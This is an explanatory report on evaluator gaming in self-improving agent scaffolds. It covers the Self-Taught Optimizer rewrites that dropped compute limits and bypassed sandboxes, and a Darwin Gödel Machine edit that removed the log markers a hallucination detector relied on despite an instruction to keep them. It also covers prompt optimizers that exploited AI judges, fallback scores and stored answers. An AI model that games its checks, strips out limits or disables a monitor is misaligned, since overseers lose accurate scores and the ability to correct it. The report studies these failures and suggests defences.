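# Evaluator gaming observed in self-improving agent scaffolds

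## Scaffolds that rewrite themselves and the scores that steer them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or calling other software. The model only turns text into text. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around it make up the agent's scaffold, which many researchers call a harness. Some agents improve by rewriting their scaffold while the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay frozen. A program tries rewrites, scores each new version on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that score best.

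How well a self-rewriting scaffold improves depends on how accurately its score measures performance. Evaluator gaming is a change to the scaffold that raises the score through a flaw in the scoring without making the agent better at the task. The term applies whether or not the effect was intended. Researchers also call it objective hacking or reward hacking.

### What a scaffold changes when the model stays the same

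*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a scaffold into four components. Context management selects the instructions, earlier messages and file contents given to the model at each step. Agent control limits the number of turns and breaks repetitive loops. The action interface turns the model's output into commands and trims the results before returning them to the model. Verification checks the work before the agent stops. A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software engineering tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

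ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how this can happen. Its official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model still saw a list of recent moves with short notes, but had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the benchmark's maintainers later measured a similar gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model scored 62.7% under the standard scaffold and 98.6% under one that preserves its reasoning, both at the highest effort setting.

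Memory matters in coding too. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold. One of them shortened old tool results as the context filled up and reacted to stalled work. With the context limited to 20,480 tokens, that configuration completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the other solved 43.

There is also good evidence that scaffolds matter much less than this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three production coding scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning did. No scaffold was consistently best across the models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and found that the choice of scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and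 the task 32%.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. The large gaps appear where a scaffold doesn't give the model something it needs, such as its own earlier reasoning. Finished products have mostly fixed such faults, so swapping one product for another makes little difference, but a loop that starts from a bare scaffold still has many of them to fix.

### One turn of an improvement loop

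An improvement loop is a cycle of proposing a scaffold change, running the new version, scoring it and deciding whether to keep it. Shah and Kathrotia ran one around Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. Their starting scaffold was 142 lines of Python with a limit of 12 turns per task, and the agent spent most of them re-reading long files.

The loop began by running this version on 12 bug-fixing tasks. A second model, the optimizer, read the records of the attempts and proposed a new context module that shortened any result more than two turns old. The revised agent then attempted the 12 tasks and 8 further validation tasks, and tests outside the agent's reach graded its work. The share of solved tasks rose fivefold, so the loop kept the module and used the new version as the starting point for the next proposal. A later proposal raised the turn limit from 12 to 18. The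 resulting agent solved more of the 12 development tasks but fewer of the 8 validation tasks, and it exceeded a cap on token use. The loop discarded that version and continued from the previous one.

Shah and Kathrotia then tested the scaffolds on 40 held-out tasks, which played no part in proposing or selecting changes. The final scaffold solved 16 and the starting scaffold solved 2. A difference that large is hard to attribute to chance, and the model itself did not change.

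Some loops keep only the current version of the agent. Others keep an archive and may use an older version as the parent of a new one. A version's lineage is the chain of ancestors from the first agent to that version. Each version inherits whatever its ancestors acquired, including exploits as well as useful tools, unless a later edit removes it. The score is the loop's only measure of the task, so the loop passes on a version that scores well by mistake just as it does one that works.

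### Degrees of control

These systems differ in who writes the changes and what the changes can alter. In the most limited systems, a separate optimizer rewrites an agent's prompt but leaves the surrounding code unchanged. A fixed designer can change more. It writes new agents in code, with their own tools and control flow, or patches those parts of an existing agent, while its own instructions stay the same from round to round.

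In other systems, the agent edits its own code. The same model attempts the tasks, reads the records of its failures and patches the scaffold it will run in next. This requires a capable coding model, and Shah and Kathrotia recommend a separate, stronger optimizer for small models.

An agent has the most control when it can also edit the procedure it uses to improve itself. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this type in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Its editable program generates candidate rewrites, scores them and returns the best one, so the system can also rewrite how it decides which candidates to keep.

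A scaffold needs little control over itself to game its evaluator, since it can rewrite a prompt to instruct an agent to exploit a careless judge. Wider control gives it more ways to affect the score, because it can edit more of the system that produces the score.

### The evaluator and the editable surface

Here, "evaluator" means everything that turns a run into a score: the tasks and the conditions under which the agent attempts them, the tests, any language model that acts as judge, the logs, the parsers that extract an answer from the output, and the code that adds up the results. An evaluator error is any gap between the score a version gets and how well it does the intended task.

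Scores can be far off even when the grading script has no faults. In early runs where Liu and Han gave their agents web access, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The copied fixes passed the tests because they were correct. The flaw was in the network settings, so Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off network access.

The editable surface is the set of files and settings that the loop can change. Ideally it would not overlap with the evaluator. Shah and Kathrotia note that, in practice, keeping test suites, grading scripts and logs in the agent's workspace simplifies setup, but an agent with write access can then weaken a test or suppress an error code. They recommend moving all of these to read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

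Logs are the hardest part to move outside the scaffold. A check on whether an agent ran its tests needs a record of its tool calls, and the scaffold usually writes that record. Even a check on a locked server may therefore depend on text that the agent's own code produces. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, one rewrite removed the markers that a test for invented tool use looked for. Append-only storage, which Shah and Kathrotia propose, stops an agent from deleting old entries, but a rewritten scaffold can still omit entries or write misleading ones. To prevent that, the record has to come from something outside the scaffold, such as the server that executes the commands.

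### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The system of Zelikman and colleagues is small enough to follow in full. An improver *I* is a program that takes a utility function *u* (code that scores a solution), a starting solution *s* and a frozen language model *L*. It asks the model for several better solutions and returns the one with the highest utility. The quality of an improver is its average result over a set of tasks *D*, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

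û(*I*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)), summed over the tasks (*u*, *s*) in *D*.

To improve itself, the improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve, with û as the utility: *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(û, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*). The main task was learning parity with noise, in which the label of each bit string depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits adds up to an odd or even number. Some training labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new strings. Average performance on 50 held-out instances rose over the first rounds with GPT-4 as the frozen model but fell with GPT-3.5.

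The first version of the utility function returned an "accuracy" of over 1000% for one rewrite. The function counted the matches between predicted and true labels and divided by the number of test items. The rewrite led to predictions in an array with unintended dimensions, and the numerical library raised no error. Zelikman and colleagues do not give the dimensions, but if, for example, 20 predictions stood in a column and 20 labels in a row, the library would compare every prediction with every label, making 400 comparisons. About half would match by chance, and 200 matches divided by 20 items gives 10, or 1000%. The utility function printed in the paper's appendix prevents this error by flattening both arrays before comparing them.

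This error was easy to notice because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the mismatch had yielded 95%, the improver would have looked excellent. Testing it on fresh problem instances would not have exposed the error if the same function scored them.

Zelikman and colleagues at first put the limits on model calls and scoring calls inside the improver, the code that could be rewritten. Later versions often removed the limits for "simplification". Where nothing enforced them, programs that ignored the limits performed better, and the improver selected those programs. The team also searched the text of 10,000 GPT-4 rewrites, without running them, for code that bypassed a sandbox. They found such code in 0.42% of rewrites, and in 0.46% when a comment in the code forbade the change, a difference within chance. The accompanying comments gave reasons such as efficiency, but the paper calls model "intent"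 ill-defined.

### Telling gaming from overfitting, luck and bugs

Scores also go wrong without any gaming, most often because of luck. A model's output varies between runs, so an unchanged agent solves somewhat different tasks each time. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores from ten reruns of one setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) opens with a gap of 5.7 points between two scaffolds for the same model, which is inside that range, though on a different benchmark. Small task sets make the problem worse. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. A loop that keeps the best of many single runs will also tend to keep lucky ones, which can be remedied by running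 the chosen version again.

Overfitting is a gain on the tasks used for selection that shrinks or vanishes on other tasks of the same kind. The gain persists when the selection tasks are rerun, but a held-out test reveals the overfitting. The higher turn limit that Shah and Kathrotia's loop rejected looks like an example, since it helped on the development tasks and hurt on the validation tasks. Luck would explain the pattern equally well, because one set had 12 tasks, the other had 8, and each task was attempted only once.

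An ordinary bug can push a score in either direction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes two scaffolds that gave the agent a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. This evaluator error lowered the agents' scores. Liu and Han found a different kind of fault in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that scored 8 to 9 points below its competitors with one model. The deficit coincided with responses that the output limit had cut off and that OpenCode did not continue. In this case the low score was accurate because the agent did worse work.

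A bug in the evaluator becomes a means of gaming once a change to the scaffold raises the score by exploiting it. The array comparison in the Self-Taught Optimizer was just a programming mistake until a rewrite scored higher because of it.

| Source of the misleading score | Run the same version again | Try new tasks with the same evaluator | Rescore the same runs with a corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
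| Gaming | Gain stays | Gain often stays | Gain disappears |
| Overfitting | Gain stays | Gain shrinks or vanishes | Gain stays |
| Luck | Gain shrinks on average | Gain shrinks on average | Gain stays |
| Evaluator bug that no edit exploits | Error usually recurs | Depends on whether the tasks trigger it | Score moves up or down |

A real case can fall into two categories at once. Shah and Kathrotia mention searches that produced lookup tables, which pass every visible check but fail on hidden inputs. Such a program has overfitted to the visible checks and also gamed an evaluator that counted passing them as completing the whole task.

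Rescoring with a corrected evaluator requires already knowing the flaw, and the usual way to find one is to read the edits. Scaffolds are easier to inspect than model weights because a person can read them. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* describes tests in which an optimizer rewrote another model's prompt under deliberately exploitable scoring. Any strategy the optimizer discovers has to appear in the prompt, and the researchers expected it to be in plain English. Code takes longer to read, but a language model can do some of the reading. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes an automated reader for GSO, a benchmark on which models try to make software faster. After a patch passes the tests, GPT-5 examines it alongside the tests, an expert's patch and a rubric that separates improvement from gaming. It does this several times, and the majority verdict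 decides. This catches patches that only satisfy the tests, but GPT-5 can also make errors, which a self-improving loop could exploit if the verdicts fed back into selection.

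## The Darwin Gödel Machine removes the markers of a hallucination test

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote one short program, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025; accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) let a coding agent rewrite its whole scaffold. In a side experiment, the researchers used the system to address its frozen model's tendency to sometimes invent tool calls and their results. One version of the agent earned a perfect score because it had stopped writing the markers that the test searched for.

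The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice, nobody can prove in advance that a change such as adding a search tool will improve a coding agent, because the effect depends on the model and the tasks. So Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test on benchmark tasks.

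### A coding agent that works on its own code

The first agent was a small Python program built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing, creating and overwriting files. Its job was to fix reported problems in software projects. Its own code was also a software project, so it could work on that code with the same two tools. The researchers assume that as an agent gets better at coding tasks, it also gets better at improving itself.

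Each round starts with a parent drawn from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the failed patch and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, creating a new agent, its child.

In the main run on SWE-bench, each child first attempted 10 tasks to test whether it could still edit code. Children that passed attempted 50 more, and the strongest attempted another 140. Every child that ran and could still edit code entered the archive, even if it scored below its parent, because a weak version may contain an idea that proves useful later. About half of the children qualified.

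The draw favours parents with high scores and few working children. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and *n* is its number of children that can still edit code, its weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.05. The stronger one is therefore about ten times as likely to become a parent, but after nine working children its weight also falls to 0.05. Agents with a perfect score drop out of the draw altogether.

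The main run lasted 80 rounds, cost about $22,000 and raised the best SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%. Typical changes let the agent view a few lines instead of a whole file, replace a single passage of text, or try several solutions and have a model choose among them.

### What the agent could not change

The agent could edit its own code, but not the rules for maintaining the archive or choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept those rules fixed because of their limited computing budget and left improving them to future work. The code repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* likewise separates the agent's main program and tools from the script that runs the loop and from the folders that hold the benchmark code.

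One sentence in the paper's ethics statement seems to conflict with this design. It describes the scope of self-improvement as "the agent's own Python codebase and evaluation harnesses", which would let the agent edit the scoring code. This is probably loose wording, since the rest of the paper describes changes only to the agent's code.

Information about the evaluator did reach the loop through o1's diagnosis prompt, which contained the hidden tests for the failed task. The agent never received these tests while working on tasks, but in principle o1 could have passed on hints that let it hard-code solutions. The prompt asked for improvements that would help with any project, and the researchers found no sign of hard-coding when they inspected logs and changes by hand.

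The agent's main program also wrote the log of its own work. This mattered little for the benchmark score, which depended on running hidden tests on the finished patch, but in the side experiment the evaluator scored the log.

### A test for invented tool calls

Claude normally requested a tool in a set format, and the scaffold ran the tool and returned the result. When the conversation became very long, Claude sometimes skipped the request and wrote both the tool call and a result as ordinary text.

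Zhang and colleagues print an example from a task on Django, a framework for building websites. Claude's text contains a test command, followed by output in which six tests pass in 0.001 seconds, although no tests had run. Claude then explains what each test verified and says the short time was expected because the tests only simulated the database program. Text like this stays in the conversation, so the agent may later treat an untested patch as tested.

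The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on this problem for 150 rounds. They kept the settings of the main experiments but changed the scoring function and cut the number of SWE-bench tasks to 3 per agent. They reasoned that an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. Scoring an agent on 3 tasks was also much cheaper, at about $18 based on their estimate of $350 for 60 tasks.

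Three tasks leave a lot of room for luck, because the model's output was partly random and it did not invent a call every time. If an unchanged agent had a 50% chance of inventing a call on each task, independently of the others, it would complete all three without inventing one an eighth of the time. The real odds depend on how strongly inventions are correlated across tasks, which the researchers do not report.

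On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log without invented tool use. Once the log had passed that check, the agent could earn up to 1 more if every call to Claude used a tool. The final score was the average total over the three tasks. The researchers do not explain the tool-use point, but it was presumably meant to stop agents from avoiding invented calls by not using tools at all.

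The hallucination detector relied on special markers that the scaffold wrote to its log whenever it executed a tool. Claude had no reason to write these markers itself, so if one appeared in Claude's own text, the model was imitating a log entry and the detector counted a hallucination. The Django example shows this kind of imitation, with labels for the tool used, the input, the result and the response that match the names of the four markers in the agent's code.

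While the agent edited its code, it could not see the functions that performed these checks. The markers had to remain visible because the agent's main program wrote them. The researchers instructed the agent not to change them.

### Nodes 96 and 114

The researchers number the agents in the run as nodes, starting with node 0. Node 96 reached 1.67, the second-highest score, and they found no gaming in it. Earlier agents in its lineage had improved the log of tool calls to make invented calls easier to detect. Agents in the lineage then tried several remedies, one of which deleted an invented call from the model's output when the scaffold determined that no tool had run.

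If each point was all or nothing, node 96's average of 1.67 over three tasks means it scored 2, 2 and 1. It would then have produced no detectable inventions and lost a single point, for a call to Claude that used no tool. However, Zhang and colleagues describe both points as ranges, so partial credit could have produced the same average. They conclude only that node 96 addresses the problem "to some extent".

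Deleting invented text is an improvement if the aim is to keep false test results out of the conversation, but it does not make the agent run the tests. If the detector read the output after the deletion, it could also have missed markers in the deleted text. The difference between repairing the agent and improving its log is therefore less clear for node 96 than it appears from the two scores.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent, but the researchers examined it and concluded that it had not solved the problem of invented tool calls. Its number suggests that it appeared late in the run, after more than a hundred other attempts, so the search may have needed many tries to find the exploit.

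### The edit that produced a perfect score

The printed change removes seven lines from the agent's main program and adds sixteen. All of them are in the function that handles the conversation with Claude.

The old function ran the requested tool and then added three entries to the log, with separate markers for the tool's name, input and result. The new function runs the tool with the same line of code but drops the three markers. It adds a single entry with the plain label "tool invocation", which contains the name, input and result. A new comment in the code gives the purpose as "Use structured format instead of text markers".

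Further down, the function handles the text that Claude writes after receiving a tool's result. The old code logged that text under a fourth marker. The new code logs it, if there is any, under the plain label "tool response". A comment again describes this as a structured format.

The new log contained everything the old one did except the labels that the detector needed. A person could still read which tools had run, what input they received and what they did. The results still went back to Claude, so the agent could work as before.

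Zhang and colleagues do not print the detection function, but their description is enough to infer how it probably failed. The detector looked for markers in Claude's own text, and Claude could copy a marker only if it had appeared earlier in the conversation. Sakana AI, which took part in the research, says in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the logs become part of the model's context. Once the scaffold stopped writing markers, Claude had none to copy. It could still invent a test run, perhaps in the new layout, but the detector would find no markers and would pass the log.

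The detector therefore gave the same result for an agent that invented no tool calls and an agent whose log had no markers. A separate count of executed tools would have distinguished them, because the evaluator could have rejected any log that had no markers even though tools had run.

The missing markers explain how node 114 earned the point for a log without inventions, but not how it earned the tool-use point. If the evaluator counted tool use by the markers, node 114 should have appeared to use no tools and lost that point on every task, but it received full marks. The evaluator may have detected tool use some other way, for example from Claude's original replies, in which case node 114 could have earned the point fairly. Or the check may have passed automatically when it had no entries to examine. The researchers do not say which happened.

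The paper also doesn't report how many invented tool calls remained in node 114's runs. The code supports the paper's conclusion, since nothing in the printed change would discourage Claude from inventing a tool call. But the lineage includes one earlier modification, which the paper does not describe, and that change could have reduced the number of invented calls. Rescoring the same runs with a working detector would have shown how much of the perfect score was false.

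### A tidy-up or an exploit

Node 114's score rose because the detector stopped working. This report counts that as evaluator gaming because it defines the term by a change's effect, not its purpose. The evidence is mixed on whether anything in the system was aiming at that result.

The edit looks like routine tidying. Programmers often replace scattered text labels with a single structured entry, and the comments describe the change that way. The agent had made similar changes in the main run. To produce node 24, for instance, it replaced the command for overwriting whole files with one for replacing a passage. Tidying can easily discard something the evaluation needs, as when rewrites of the Self-Taught Optimizer dropped their limits for "simplification".

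The task also directed the agent to this part of the code. Any attempt to separate real tool calls from invented ones is likely to start with the log, as the lineage of node 96 did. The markers were in the middle of the code that the agent had the most reason to rewrite. The hidden checking functions make a precisely planned exploit even less likely, because the agent could not read how the detector used the markers.

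The main evidence on the other side is the instruction to leave the markers alone. An agent that follows instructions should not have made this edit, however tidy the result. The agent may even have been able to tell from the instruction that the markers mattered to somebody, although not how. The researchers do not print the instruction's exact wording. They write that it forbade changing the markers, while Sakana AI writes that it forbade removing them. This small difference matters because the printed edit does not redefine any marker and only stops the program from using them, so a literal reader could miss that it breaks a rule against changes.

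It is also unclear which model proposed the new format. In the main experiments, o1 wrote the request and Claude carried it out. The researchers say they kept their other settings for the side experiment, so o1 may have proposed the structured log. Zhang and colleagues do not print the request that led to node 114, or say whether o1 received the instruction about the markers. They say they hid the checking functions from the coding agent, but do not specify what o1 could see.

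The researchers found that gaming occurred more frequently when they did not hide the checking functions. This is the best evidence that some gaming depended on knowledge of the evaluator, because purely accidental damage to the markers should be about as common either way. They do not report the rate of gaming in either condition or the number of runs, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also do not say whether the agent could edit the functions when it could see them. If it could, some of the difference may come from easier access to the evaluator rather than a better understanding of it.

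The Decoder, a technology news site, was more definite, writing that the system "deliberately" removed the markers. The published evidence does not establish that, because a deliberate exploit and an unplanned change would have received the same score. Over 150 rounds of changes, with a score that rewarded a broken detector, the loop could have produced node 114 without any plan to deceive the test.

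### The faked test log was a different problem

This case involves two separate events that accounts often conflate. In one, Claude wrote out passing results for tests that never ran. In the other, an edit removed the markers. Sakana AI describes both as the system hacking its reward function, the code that computes its score. Zhang and colleagues treat the invented results as a hallucination by the frozen model and apply the term "objective hacking" only to the removal of the markers.

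It is better to distinguish Claude's invented tool calls from the removal of the markers, as the paper does. Claude tended to invent tool calls in long conversations, which required no change to the scaffold. Doing so gave the agent no obvious advantage on SWE-bench, where the evaluator runs its own tests on the patch. An agent that invents a passing test result may stop before finding a bug, which would tend to lower its score. Removing the markers changed the scaffold and raised the score used for selection.

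Inventing a log can be a form of gaming if the evaluator accepts the log as proof that the agent ran its tests, but the evaluator in the hallucination experiment penalized invented logs. The sources do not describe an agent that faked test results to win points and then disabled the detector to hide the fraud, although calling both the invented logs and the removal of the markers reward hacking suggests that sequence.

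Neither event explains the gains on the main benchmark. The marker edit came from the separate 150-round run, which had its own score. The researchers use the invented Django tests to illustrate the fault that this run was meant to correct, but they don't say which run the example came from. A false tool log would not by itself make a faulty patch pass SWE-bench's tests. The researchers separately tested whether the benchmark gains reflect general skill by moving the best agents to other models and tasks.

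The number of marker removals is also uncertain. The paper documents only node 114, while Sakana AI writes that the system removed markers "in some cases". Neither source gives the number, scores or code of any other cases.

### What the record of changes could catch

The archive records each agent's changes and ancestry. Sakana AI says this traceable lineage made the gaming quick to detect. Node 114 supports the claim, because a reader can compare it with its parent and see where the markers disappeared. The same exploit would be much harder to find in a system that stored only its latest version.

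Node 114 was also unusually easy to catch because it had the highest score in the run and only two modifications to read. An exploit that raised a score from 1.0 to 1.3, ten modifications into a lineage, would have attracted less attention. The code comments would not have helped, because they describe a harmless change in format. To recognize the problem, a reader had to know that the hidden detector searched for those markers. The researchers knew this, but an outsider given only the agent's code would not.

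The record does not prevent a bad score from steering the search. The system scores new agents without human intervention, so an exploit can influence the choice of parents before anyone reads the code. If the researchers treated 2.0 as a perfect score, the parent rule happened to stop node 114 from passing on its edit, because agents with perfect scores cannot have children. They do not explain how they adapted the rule, written for scores between 0 and 1, to the new scale. A partial exploit that scored just below the maximum would have stayed eligible and been among the most likely parents.

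Zhang and colleagues say they also ran the agents in sandboxes with strict time limits, restricted the agents' network access, and monitored their performance and code changes. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour and describe the changes as "primarily" focused on coding ability. Sakana AI makes the stronger claim in a post that the changes focused "solely" on coding ability, although the same post describes the removal of the markers. These precautions address damage outside the experiment, but a sandbox does not protect a score if the evaluator trusts a log that the agent writes inside it.

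The researchers acknowledge that a loop can amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations if its benchmark does not capture everything they want from an agent. They also warn that repeated changes could make the code too complex for people to understand, which would weaken the protection that a readable lineage provides. They suggest, among other things, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. For the hallucination test, that part would have to record the tool calls as well as check them.

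Sakana AI concedes that catching this case does not solve the larger problem and that more work is needed to prevent such attempts. The team has released the system's code, and the repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* links to the model output logs from the paper's experiments, so others can look for less obvious cases.

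## Prompt optimizers that exploited an AI judge and its fallback scores

The hallucination test that node 114 defeated was ordinary code that searched a log for fixed markers. Many tasks have no such markers. Deciding whether a contract review explains a problem well requires reading it, and developers often give that job to a second language model, known as an AI judge. Vansh Wahi, an AI research engineer, spent months running improvement loops that relied on AI judges and published a field study of their failures in September 2026. In one loop, a judge's grading instructions disappeared from its prompt, and the loop promoted that judge because its score improved without them.

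These loops have less control than the Darwin Gödel Machine because the optimizer, a language model, can change only another agent's prompt.

### The field study

The loops worked on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. They ran about 50 rounds of rewriting on ten sets of test cases, which Wahi calls suites. The agents, judges and optimizers all ran on two capability tiers of one model family. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes: biased judges, faults in the scoring code, wrong reference answers and reward hacking. He counts eleven types of failure, although the study's catalogue has twelve entries.

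Wahi came across these failures while pursuing other goals, so the catalogue does not show how common each one is. The systems are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs. Each pass rate comes from a single run. Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by one case at most, but the suites ranged from 9 to 100 cases and most had fewer than 20. In the smallest suite, one case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), also by Wahi, adds no new experiments with language models but narrows several of the study's claims.

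### A deleted rubric and a better score

A judge needs testing before anybody relies on it. One early loop therefore rewrote the judge's own prompt and favoured versions whose scores came closer to human scores on a five-point scale. It measured closeness by mean absolute error, the average distance between the two. If *h*ᵢ is the human score for item *i*, *j*ᵢ is the judge's score and *n* is the number of items, then

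MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*j*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|

and a lower value is better.

The model that proposed rewrites replaced the entire rubric, the part of the prompt that explains how to score, with a placeholder reading "[...Core Rubrics...]". It may have been abbreviating the rubric rather than deleting it, but Wahi gives no cause. Without the rubric, the judge answered in free text that had none of the labelled fields the scoring program needed. The parser found no scores and raised an error, and the error-handling code filled in a 3 on every scale without reporting the failure. Mean absolute error fell from 0.96 with the original judge to 0.92 with the constant 3s, so the loop chose the prompt without the rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

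An invented example with five items shows how a constant can beat a judge that has some skill.

| Item | Human score | Judge's score | Judge's error | Fallback score | Fallback error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.8 |

The invented judge's scores are erratic and too high, but they average 4.5 for the two best items and 3.5 for the two worst, so they would help somebody choose the better items. The fallback score is the same for every item, yet its error is a third lower. Mean absolute error is lower for scores near the middle of the human scores, and the constant that minimizes it is their median. In Wahi's loop, the original judge gave scattered 4s and 5s, which were further from the human scores than a flat 3. Checking whether the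 judge's scores rose and fell with the human scores would have exposed the problem, because a constant score never changes.

A harsher default causes the opposite error. In another loop, a rewrite changed an agent's output from a single structured record to a list. The findings in the list were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format. The run then either stopped or scored 0%, depending on how the surrounding code handled the crash. A score of 0% made the loop undo a sound change. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes tests for agents written in Java, recommends marking a malformed reply from a judge as unassessed and sending it for review. It also recommends recording the rate of invalid replies, which would have been close to 100% for the gutted prompt.

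### Wording that satisfied the judge

Another loop optimized the prompt of an agent that flagged and explained defects. A judge compared each explanation with a reference and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with fixed wording full of those terms. Wahi reports that the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

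This was evaluator gaming without any broken rule or misused tool. However, the rise does not prove that the newly accepted explanations were bad. The study also describes a judge of this type failing an agent that had found the right clause and given a valid reason, because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. So some of the explanations that failed at first may have been sound, which would mean the earlier score was too low. Wahi does not report how human readers rated the explanations before and after the change.

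The study also doesn't report how many explanations the judge graded. With suites of up to 100 cases, 23.1% and 80.0% can come from the same total only if that total is 65. The judge may have graded a different number in each run, which would make the two percentages less comparable.

AI judges have rewarded presentation in other settings too. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model that learned, through changes to its weights, to format its answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. Its GPT-4o judge then marked wrong answers as correct. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, only 6.7% of the answers the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. The researchers later switched to a simpler judge and did not see the behaviour again.

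*PREFPO* reports that existing prompt optimizers tend to produce prompts that game the evaluation criteria. Part of that evidence depends on another AI judge, a language model that flagged suspicious prompts. In the tests with deliberately exploitable scoring mentioned earlier, Biddulph and Carroll found that the optimized prompts described the exploits in readable language. A reader could probably spot an instruction to cheat, but would find it harder to object to an instruction to use standard terminology, since that may be good advice for a contract reviewer.

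### Stored answers and a corrupted label

In some early runs, the agents could read the stored reference answers and copied them. On a suite of 47 contract cases, Wahi measured a pass rate of 100% in these runs and 68.1% after removing access to the answers. Pass rates on five other suites also reached 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without access.

The agents found the answers while working on the tasks, so the inflated scores do not show that an optimizer discovered the exploit. The scores would still mislead an optimizer, because a suite with a perfect score has no failures left to fix. The gap may overstate how much of the score was false, because the clean runs removed the agents' file tools as well as the stored answers. At least one prompt required its agent to read a reference file before proceeding, so four cases timed out until an instruction to work without the file was added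 at the top of that section. Wahi does not say which suite this affected.

In a different failure, a wrong reference answer led the optimizer to damage the agent. A program converted reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular string in the accompanying data. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. It therefore gave the label "compliant" to an agreement that lacked the tax clauses its jurisdiction required.

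The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the incorrect label and counted the answer as a false alarm. The optimizer then treated the correct answer as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent now agreed better with the labels but no longer had the rules it needed to catch the missing clauses. Wahi gives no figures for the change. A more capable judge would not have helped if it had trusted the same label, but anyone who knew the tax rules could have recognized the deletion as a mistake.

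### Six rounds of work on the judge

When the judges erred, they often scored programs too high. One judge rated a program 4 out of 5 for robustness even though it kept using more memory until it crashed. A human expert rated it 1. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had noticed the code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably have helped little.

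Wahi tried to correct the code-quality judge by revising its prompt. The table gives the results on 54 code directories. An exact match means the judge gave the same score as the reference label. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
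| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscriptions left open in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of new rubric text made almost no difference. The sixth round left the rubric unchanged but required the judge to write its reasons before its score instead of after it. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so the reasons can affect the score only if the judge writes them first.

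Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points, measured from round 5, which had the fewest matches. Compared with the original rubric, the gain is 5.6 points, or three directories. That is a small difference for single runs, although the drop in mean absolute error also suggests an improvement.

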